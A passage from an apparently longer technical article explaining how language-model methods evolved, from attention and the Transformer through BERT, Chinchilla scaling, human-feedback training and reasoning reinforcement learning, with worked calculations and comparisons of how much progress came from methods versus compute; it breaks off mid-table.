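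The usual score for translations is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many of a translation's words and two- to four-word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same text, and it penalises translations that are too short. Five LSTM pairs working together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for an older statistical system that was phrase-based. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs (graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once).

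Much of that score came from reversing the word order of the English sentences. When Sutskever and colleagues did this, the BLEU score of a single LSTM rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Their explanation was that reversal puts the first English words right before the first French ones, so the network has fewer steps to bridge when it starts learning which words correspond.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck. Their encoder produces one vector *h* for every English word. Before the decoder writes French word *i*, a small network scores how relevant each English word *j* is to the decoder's current state. A softmax turns the scores into weights *α* that sum to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average

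$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

This operation is called attention. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the largest weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", and then to "European".

The network with attention scored 26.75 and the one without it scored 17.82. Both were trained on the same data with the same procedure, so more text can't explain the difference. The gap was widest on long sentences, where quality dropped steeply without attention but held steady with it, even at 50 words or more.

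Sutskever and colleagues' LSTM also coped well with long sentences, without attention. A single copy scored 30.6 on the same test set, while Bahdanau and colleagues' model reached 28.45 after longer training. The LSTM had four layers and 384 million parameters, so a large enough network with reversed input could make up for the lack of attention.

### One attention step

Both of these systems were still built around recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and used attention wherever the model had to combine information from different words. In self-attention, the words in a sentence attend to other words in the same sentence. Other researchers had already used self-attention in smaller roles, but as far as Vaswani and colleagues knew, no earlier model of this kind had relied on it entirely.

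*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine what "bank" means, while a self-attention layer compares the two words directly.

To make that comparison, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would be useful to the token, the key represents what information the token offers to others, and the value is the content it passes on. Nobody specifies what any of these should contain. Training adjusts the matrices until the predictions improve. The whole operation is

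$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key. *QK*ᵀ is a table of the dot product of each query with each key.

Take one token with the query (1, 0) in a text of three tokens whose keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

1. The dot products of the query with the three keys are 1, 0 and 1.
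2. Keys have two numbers here, so the layer divides by √2 and gets 0.71, 0 and 0.71.
3. The exponentials are 2.03, 1 and 2.03, which sum to 5.06.
4. Dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40.
5. If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), their weighted average is about (6, 4), which is the output for this token.

The division by √*d*ₖ matters more with longer keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ. With 64 entries, as in the 2017 model, a typical dot product is about 8 in size. A softmax over the scores 8 and 0 gives weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. At these weights, a small change in the scores has little effect, so the gradients used in training are close to zero. Dividing by √64 changes the scores to 1 and 0, and the weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

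### The rest of the network

A single set of weights produces a single average, but representing a verb may require separate information about its subject and its object. The Transformer therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base model has eight heads, and each uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers instead of the full 512, so together they need about as much computation as one full-width head. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

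Attention ignores word order. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs and changes nothing else, a property that *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) calls permutation equivariance. "Dog" would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". To prevent this, Vaswani and colleagues add a position signal to each embedding:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)}=\sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),\qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)}=\cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

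Here *pos* is the token's position, *d* is the length of the embedding and *i* indexes the pairs of entries. The wavelengths run from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. Moving a fixed number of positions along the text always applies the same linear transformation to this signal, which the team hoped would make relative positions easy to learn.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately:

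$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward network expands each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. In each encoder layer, this network has roughly 2.1 million parameters, about twice as many as attention, which has about 1 million. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to their input (a residual connection), and a normalisation step then rescales the sum.

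The encoder is a stack of six such layers. The decoder also has six, each with an extra attention step in which the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the encoder. Bahdanau and colleagues had already used attention to connect the decoder to the encoder in this way.

The decoder also needs a mask. During training the complete correct translation is available, so the network can predict all its words at once. But without a mask, the position that should predict the sixth word could copy it. The mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If the third token in the example above came later in the text than the token with the query, the other two weights would become 0.67 and 0.33.

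Masking lets a Transformer train on all the tokens in a sequence in parallel, but the model still generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones.

### Why the design suited GPUs

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrence on three criteria. In the table, *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of each token's vector.

| Criterion | Self-attention | Recurrence |
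|---|---|---|
| Computation per layer | grows as *n*²*d* | grows as *nd*² |
| Steps that must happen in sequence | constant | grows as *n* |
| Longest path between two tokens | constant | grows as *n* |

A self-attention layer takes less computation than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens (*n*) than each vector has numbers (*d*). For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, *n*²*d* for self-attention is about 1.3 million, and *nd*² for recurrence is about 13.1 million.

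That tenfold advantage doesn't carry over to the whole network. The matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the combined output need 4*d*² multiplications per token, and the feed-forward network needs another 8*d*². An LSTM layer of the same width needs about 8*d*². A complete Transformer layer therefore does more arithmetic per token than an LSTM layer, even on short sentences.

The second criterion explains why the Transformer was still faster. A GPU is efficient when it performs a very large number of multiplications at once. A recurrent network has to finish each token before starting the next, which splits the work into many small pieces. Processing many sentences in parallel helps, but fewer sentences fit in the GPU's memory when they are long. A Transformer processes all the tokens of all the sentences in each layer with a few large matrix multiplications.

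In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) compared the training speed of their improved LSTM translator with that of the larger version of the Transformer. The LSTM had almost the same number of parameters and needed 10% fewer operations per sentence pair. Yet each GPU processed only 30 sentence pairs per second when training the LSTM, compared with 50 for the Transformer. The same chip therefore did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second with the Transformer.

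The third criterion is the number of steps between two tokens, which affects learning because traces of early words and the training signal both fade over the many steps of a recurrent network. Sutskever and colleagues got better results by reversing their source sentences, which suggests how much the number of steps matters. In self-attention, any two tokens are one step apart.

The drawback is the *n*² term, because attention compares every token with every other. A sentence of 50 tokens needs 2,500 scores per head and layer, while a document of 4,000 tokens needs 16 million. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) trained Transformers to write the opening of a Wikipedia article from its source documents. On 16-gigabyte GPUs, the standard attention layers ran out of memory beyond 4,000 tokens.

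With six layers, eight heads and four bytes per number, one copy of the attention weights takes about 3 gigabytes of memory for 4,000 tokens and about 23 gigabytes for 11,000. Liu, Saleh and colleagues had to change the attention to reach 11,000 tokens. Some layers compared tokens only within blocks of 256, and others merged each run of three keys into one.

### Translation results and training cost

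The table compares the Transformer with its main rivals. GNMT was Google's LSTM system, ConvS2S was a convolutional network from Facebook, and MoE was an LSTM system with a "mixture of experts" layer, explained below. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Training compute is in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| System | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
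|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 180 | 41.16 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

On English–German translation, the big Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, two points above the best earlier ensemble, with the same training compute as a single GNMT model. The base Transformer also beat every earlier system, after training for 12 hours on eight GPUs. It used a seventh of GNMT's compute, so its compute-equivalent gain over GNMT on this test was more than 7.

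English–French had eight times as many sentence pairs, and there the base model scored lower than all the rivals in the table. The big model, with the same method and seven times the compute, gained 3.7 points over it and took the lead. The new method needed some scale to win on the larger task. (Vaswani and colleagues give the French score as 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but as 41.0 in the text.)

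Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation used in training by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by the speed that each type of GPU can sustain. The result measures how much GPU capacity a system occupied, including any capacity that a recurrent network left idle. This is a sensible measure of expense, but it does not separate the amount of arithmetic from how efficiently the chip can perform it.

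BLEU scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one translation system under several common settings and got differences of up to 1.8 points. He could not establish whether Vaswani and colleagues had ignored capital letters when scoring the Transformer. Ignoring them added about half a point on English–German, which is too little to explain the Transformer's lead on that language pair.

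Chen and colleagues, including two of the Transformer's inventors, removed most of this uncertainty by training the rival designs in one framework on identical data. The big Transformer still led by almost three points on English–German, scoring 27.94 to ConvS2S's 25.01.

But their improved LSTM system scored 28.49, and it was also slightly ahead on English–French, at 41.00 against 40.73. They gave it several techniques that the Transformer used, including multi-head attention, normalisation within the layers, and label smoothing (training the model to reserve a little probability for the wrong answers). With these and other changes, the recurrent network scored almost four points higher than GNMT. It needed about 1,280 GPU-hours for German, against 768 for the Transformer.

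So at this size, removing recurrence increased speed, while translation quality depended largely on techniques that worked in either architecture. Some of those techniques, most importantly multi-head attention, did come from the 2017 paper. The test was also easy for recurrent models, because single sentences are short enough for an LSTM with attention to handle.

### What mattered inside the Transformer

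Vaswani and colleagues also changed the base model one part at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of English–German sentences:

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads instead of 8 | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of 6 | 23.7 |
| Feed-forward width of 4,096 instead of 2,048 | 26.2 |
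| Learned position vectors instead of sine waves | 25.7 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |

Dropout, a technique older than the Transformer, randomly sets some numbers to zero during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Leaving it out hurt performance more than reducing the number of attention heads from eight to one. The sine waves turned out to be unnecessary. None of these experiments replaced self-attention with a recurrent layer, so they can't show how much the paper's central change helped. Chen and colleagues' comparison comes closer to showing that.

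Label smoothing raised the Transformer's translation score by half a point but worsened its perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Someone judging the model only as a language model would have dropped the technique.

### From translator to general language model

Translation researchers adopted the design quickly. According to the review *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), virtually all systems in the main 2018 news translation competition used it. Early results suggested that it could work for other tasks too. Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer version, with little tuning, to analyse the grammar of sentences, and at its best it outscored all but two of the earlier systems they listed.

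Liu, Saleh and colleagues turned the Transformer into a general language model mostly by deleting its encoder, which almost halved the number of parameters. The decoder already predicted each token from the previous ones and needed the encoder only for access to the source text. They joined the source documents and the target article into one sequence, with a separator between them, and trained the decoder to predict every token. To generate an article, they gave the model the source documents and the separator and let it continue.

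The encoder-decoder model could not learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens, while the decoder-only model kept improving up to 4,000. The two models produced articles of similar quality. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real article, the best encoder-decoder scored 34.2 and the best plain decoder-only model scored 33.6. An LSTM scored only 12.7, but it was small, with two layers of 128 units, so its low score is weak evidence about the value of recurrence.

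This change greatly widened the choice of training data. A translation model needs pairs of matching sentences, and the larger of the two 2017 collections had 36 million, whereas a decoder that predicts every token can train on any text. It can also handle many tasks with the same architecture, because a question and its answer, or a document and its summary, are text followed by more text. GPT and BERT, both from 2018, were pretrained on unpaired text, GPT using the decoder and BERT using the encoder.

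The Transformer therefore helped in both ways a method can. It needed less GPU time to reach a given translation score, and it let researchers use far more computation, because training ran in parallel and suitable text was no longer limited to translations.

### What survives of the 2017 design

Current models use successors to most of the Transformer's original parts, but a few parts have hardly changed. The right-hand column describes common choices in open models of 2025 and 2026.

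| Part | 2017 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Attention | Separate keys and values for every head | Heads share keys and values, or attend to part of the text |
| Position signal | Sine waves added to embeddings | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Feed-forward network | Negative numbers set to zero | Gated, often divided into experts |
| Normalisation | After each step | Usually before each step |
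| Residual connections | Yes | Yes |

The small test models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) are typical. The 1.3-billion-parameter version is a decoder with 24 layers and 32 query heads, but only 16 sets of keys and values, so two query heads share each set. While generating text, the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and sharing them halves the memory they take up.

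The model encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's place in the text. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The rotation speeds use the same constant, 10,000, as the sine waves in the 2017 Transformer. The feed-forward network multiplies two transformed copies of its input, entry by entry, so one controls how much of the other gets through, much like a gate in an LSTM. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists the same kinds of rotation and gating in Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-LLM and Gemma, models from three different companies.

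In many large models, the feed-forward network has become a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of parallel networks from which a small selection process picks a few for each token. Mixtral, a 2024 model described in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active for any token. The idea is older than the Transformer. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, had already led the work on the MoE system that the Transformer is compared with in the results above.

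Attention is now the part of the Transformer that varies most between models, largely because of the *n*² term. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026. K2-Horizon uses full attention. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 60 of the 70 layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens, a restriction that Vaswani and colleagues proposed for very long texts. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B bring back a form of recurrence in three of every four layers, which carry a running state from token to token. The fourth layer uses attention to retrieve information from the earlier text.

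## Which later advances came from a change of method?

Four later advances might rank with word2vec and the Transformer: pretraining followed by adaptation (2018), the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text (2022), training on human feedback (2022), and reinforcement learning for long reasoning (2024 and 2025). All four mainly changed how people train a network rather than how they build it.

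### Pretraining a whole network

Word2vec pretrained only a table of word vectors. In 2018 several groups pretrained entire networks on plain text and then adapted them to each task.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo. It combines two LSTM language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. The team trained both on the text of the 2013 billion-word benchmark and froze them. They then fed the networks' internal vectors to existing programs as an extra input. For word *k*, a program receives

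$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_j s_j h_{k,j}$$

where *h* is the vector from layer *j*, the weights *s* sum to one, and *γ* scales the result. Each program learns its own *s* and *γ*, so it can rely more on the lower layers, which hold more grammar, or on the higher ones, which hold more meaning.

Adding ELMo to the baseline programs set new records on all six tasks the team tried and cut the programs' errors by 6% to 25%. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the score for overlap with the correct answer (F1) rose from 81.1 to 85.8. These gains came from a weaker language model than the network it was based on, whose dimensions the team had halved to save computation. The original network had a perplexity of 30.0, and the smaller version averaged 39.7 (lower is better).

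ELMo's users still trained the rest of their model from scratch. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted the whole pretrained network, a method they called ULMFiT. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had proposed this in 2015, but their version needed millions of documents from the task's own field. Howard and Ruder argued that the idea was sound but that researchers had not known how to train such a network without erasing what it had already learned.

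ULMFiT adapts a pretrained language model to text classification using several training techniques. Lower layers change more slowly than higher ones, because each layer's learning rate is that of the layer above divided by 2.6. The learning rate rises briefly and then falls slowly. When the final classifier is trained, the layers are unfrozen one at a time, starting from the top. ULMFiT cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of the six datasets tested. On film reviews, 100 labelled examples worked as well as 10 times that many without pretraining, or 100 times as many if the model was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The network was an ordinary LSTM, and the pretraining text was only 103 million words of Wikipedia, about a sixtieth of what Mikolov and colleagues had used for their larger word2vec runs, so scale can't explain much of the improvement.

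In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pre-trained a Transformer decoder, GPT, to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books. To adapt it to a task, they added one output layer and wrote each example as a single sequence, such as a passage, a question and a possible answer. GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets.

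The team also measured how much each component contributed. GPT averaged 74.7 over eight tasks. The average fell to 69.1 with an LSTM in place of the Transformer, and to 59.9 with a Transformer but no pretraining. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of network on these tasks, though the LSTM had only one layer and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Removing pretraining also removed most of the text and computation, but pretraining was valuable because it made it possible to use that text.

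### What BERT's training objective added

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, objected that GPT used only the words to the left of the one it was predicting. The words on both sides help a model fill in the blank in "she deposited the ___ at the bank". But if a network with several layers uses the words on both sides of every word, information about the word it has to predict leaks back through that word's neighbours.

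BERT avoids this by hiding words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model learns to recover them. Because the mask symbol never occurs in the tasks that the model is later adapted to, the program replaces only 80% of the chosen tokens with it, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text, a task called next-sentence prediction.

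On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT averaged 75.1 and a BERT of the same size (110 million parameters) averaged 79.6. A larger BERT with 340 million parameters reached 82.1. But BERT had trained on about 3.3 billion words and GPT on about 0.8 billion, so Devlin and colleagues also compared the objectives on identical data:

| Training objective | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SQuAD |
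|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words and next sentence | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Left to right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |

BERT's masked training beat left-to-right training by 10 points on SQuAD, but this gap exaggerates the benefit of masking, since a left-to-right model has to mark an answer without seeing what comes after it. Adding a two-way LSTM on top of the left-to-right model raised its score to 84.9 and cut the gap to 3 points. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, masking added 1.8 points, about as much as the 2.2 points gained by tripling the parameters from the smaller BERT to the larger one.

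A year later, *RoBERTa* (2019) retested these choices. It kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, in larger batches, on more than ten times as much text. It also dropped next-sentence prediction, and results stayed the same or improved slightly, according to a summary in *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024). This casts doubt on the 3.5 points that next-sentence prediction had seemed to add on QNLI. *RoBERTa* concluded that Google had trained BERT far too little. *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024) reports that RoBERTa matched or beat every method published since BERT, so more text and computation could have produced much of that later progress.

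### Chinchilla's correction

By 2021, pretrained models had hundreds of billions of parameters, and their builders had to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the parameters means halving the text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that as compute grows, the model should grow faster than the text.

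Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They predicted that DeepMind's Gopher would have done better with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and trained a model called Chinchilla to check:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
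| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

The compute figures come from the six-operations rule. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The reasoning follows from the scaling law in the first section, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ. With compute fixed, making *N* 1% larger makes *D* about 1% smaller. This lowers the second term by about *a*% and raises the third by about *b*%. At the best division the two changes cancel:

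$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a}=b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

As compute *C* grows, the best number of parameters *N* therefore grows as *C* to the power *b*/(*a* + *b*), and the best amount of training text *D* grows as *C* to the power *a*/(*a* + *b*). Hoffmann and colleagues found that *N* and *D* should grow at about the same rate, which happens when *a* and *b* are about equal. With a hundred times the compute, the best model then has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the text.

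Chinchilla was still a Transformer that predicted the next token. Only *N* and *D* changed in the formula, not the constants, so the improvement came from using scale better. We can still calculate a compute-equivalent gain for it. If both exponents are 1/3 and the two terms are equal at Chinchilla's size, Gopher's reducible loss is 15% higher than Chinchilla's. A model with Chinchilla's proportions could then match Gopher with about half of Gopher's compute, which is a gain of about 2.

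In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the gain was 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels. They calculate that the two recipes perform about equally at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that the gap grows at larger sizes. Later researchers traced the mistaken advice to those small sizes, a parameter count that left out the embeddings, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

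Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio. A company trains a model once but may run it billions of times, so training a small model for longer can be worthwhile. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that kept improving on up to 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model.

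### Training on human feedback

A model that has learned to continue text doesn't necessarily answer questions. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, might follow a question with more questions, because many documents contain lists of them.

OpenAI addressed this in InstructGPT (2022) with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), with the same σ as in negative sampling. An answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the last step of this kind of training as optimising the language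 model to produce answers that people prefer.

Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two models had the same network design and the preferred one was 135 times smaller, so size can't explain the result. If both were pretrained on the same amount of text, the compute-equivalent gain was above 100.

That number applies only to raters' preferences, which the team had trained the smaller model to satisfy. It doesn't show that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one. There is also no reason to expect the extra training to improve perplexity on ordinary text, since it had a different aim. Human feedback changed which of a pretrained model's possible answers users saw, and for many users that mattered more than a hundredfold increase in size.

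### Reinforcement learning for long reasoning

Human raters are slow, and they can mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace them. Under the usual rule, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 (2024), and DeepSeek used it to train R1 (2025). Both models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in DeepSeek's approach the model generates its own reasoning steps and training reinforces the patterns that work, which reduces the need for worked examples written by people.

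DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If a model makes 16 attempts and 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct attempt scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less so. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

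In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, their central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the training compute.

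A gain of 10 is unusual. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies often find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times their compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. But the estimate rests on guesses about which base model each reasoning model came from. For Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training.

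The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3 from each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with ten times the pretraining compute would have about 3.2 times the parameters, and each token would take about 3.2 times as much compute to generate. Reasoning therefore achieves such a gain with less training compute but uses more compute per answer, unless the user turns the thinking off for easy questions.

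The gain varies widely between tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and gains of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Scores rose greatly in competition mathematics but barely in guessing where someone took a photograph. Ho and Berg note that benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, which favours this kind of training.

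### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggests that the base models could already find the solutions but rarely did.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where a model's output differs before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4%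 of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not recover the rest, and neither did concentrating the base model's probabilities on the answers it already favoured. Using the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. The trained model had learned something specific about what to write at those points, though the base model could write nearly everything else.

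*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by improving simple steps until the model can combine them. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. Whether this is a new ability depends partly on whether a model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts already had it. The practical difference is large, since few people would check 1,000 answers to find the correct one.

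There is less evidence on scale. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each gained about 13 points on MATH-500, an easier test. On the two most recent AIME years in their study, the 4-billion model gained 11 to 13 points, while the 8-billion model, which started from a higher score, gained only 5 to 7. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all of these models are small. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI concentrated for GPT-5 on scaling up the training that follows pretraining, using a smaller model, so it evidently expected good results at larger scale. Outsiders can't check how well this works because, as Epoch AI points out, companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

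### New ideas, corrections and old ideas that became workable

In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected earlier advice on how to balance model size and training data, and developers could apply the correction to models they were already building. RoBERTa similarly corrected how BERT was trained.

Most of the other advances were old ideas that became workable. Dai and Le had fine-tuned a language model three years before ULMFiT, but they lacked a way to do it with little data. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing programs on human preferences in 2017, but a similar method could produce a useful assistant only once pretrained models could write fluent answers for people to compare. Rewarding a program for correct results is an even older idea, and it works for reasoning only when the base model sometimes succeeds. Human feedback and reasoning training therefore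 depended on earlier scaling, even though neither needed much additional compute.

Word2vec belongs in the same group, since it made a ten-year-old idea, learned embeddings, practical for billions of words.

The Transformer has a better claim to be new because it removed recurrence, although attention already existed. Among the later advances, BERT's masked objective comes closest to a new idea, but it too had predecessors. The cloze test, introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is, had people fill in missing words, and an LSTM system from 2016 predicted single words from the context on both sides. Today's general-purpose models have mostly returned to GPT's left-to-right objective, which lets the same network learn from text and generate it.

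## How much of the measured progress came from methods?

The previous sections compared one method at a time with a predecessor, usually on a few tasks. Multiplying those gains would not give a reliable total, because the tasks differ and the methods overlap. Several teams have tried to measure the total directly, and their results conflict. One estimate of the efficiency gain from methods is 22,000-fold over about a decade. A team that retrained old designs could account for a 3,360-fold gain, most of it extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

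### A trend fitted to published results

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered test results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. After dropping incomplete records, they had 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they knew the publication date, the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, and the perplexity on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text.

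They fitted a scaling law in which the date also lowers the loss. In the notation of the first section, their preferred version is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^a}\,e^{-p(Y-Y_0)}+\frac{B}{D^b}\,e^{-q(Y-Y_0)}$$

where *Y* is the publication year, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *p* and *q* set how fast methods improve. (They left out the constant *E* because their data could not determine it.) A later date lowers the first term just as extra parameters would, so one year of progress is worth multiplying *N* by *e* to the power *p*/*a*. It is also worth multiplying *D* by *e* to the power *q*/*b*. Since compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the yearly gain in compute is the product of the two.

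By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a roughly 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2014 and 2023. That total is very sensitive to the rate, since halving exactly every 8.4 months for nine years would give only about a 7,400-fold gain. The researchers caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain near 22,000-fold.

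Over the same years, the computation actually used for training grew about a million-fold. That is 20 doublings from compute, compared with about 14 from methods.

They also asked how much each factor had contributed to the fall in perplexity between particular pairs of models. The answer depends on the order in which one adds the factors, so they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all possible orders. Some of their results, with the contributions of parameters and data added together as "scale":

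| From | To | Scale | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
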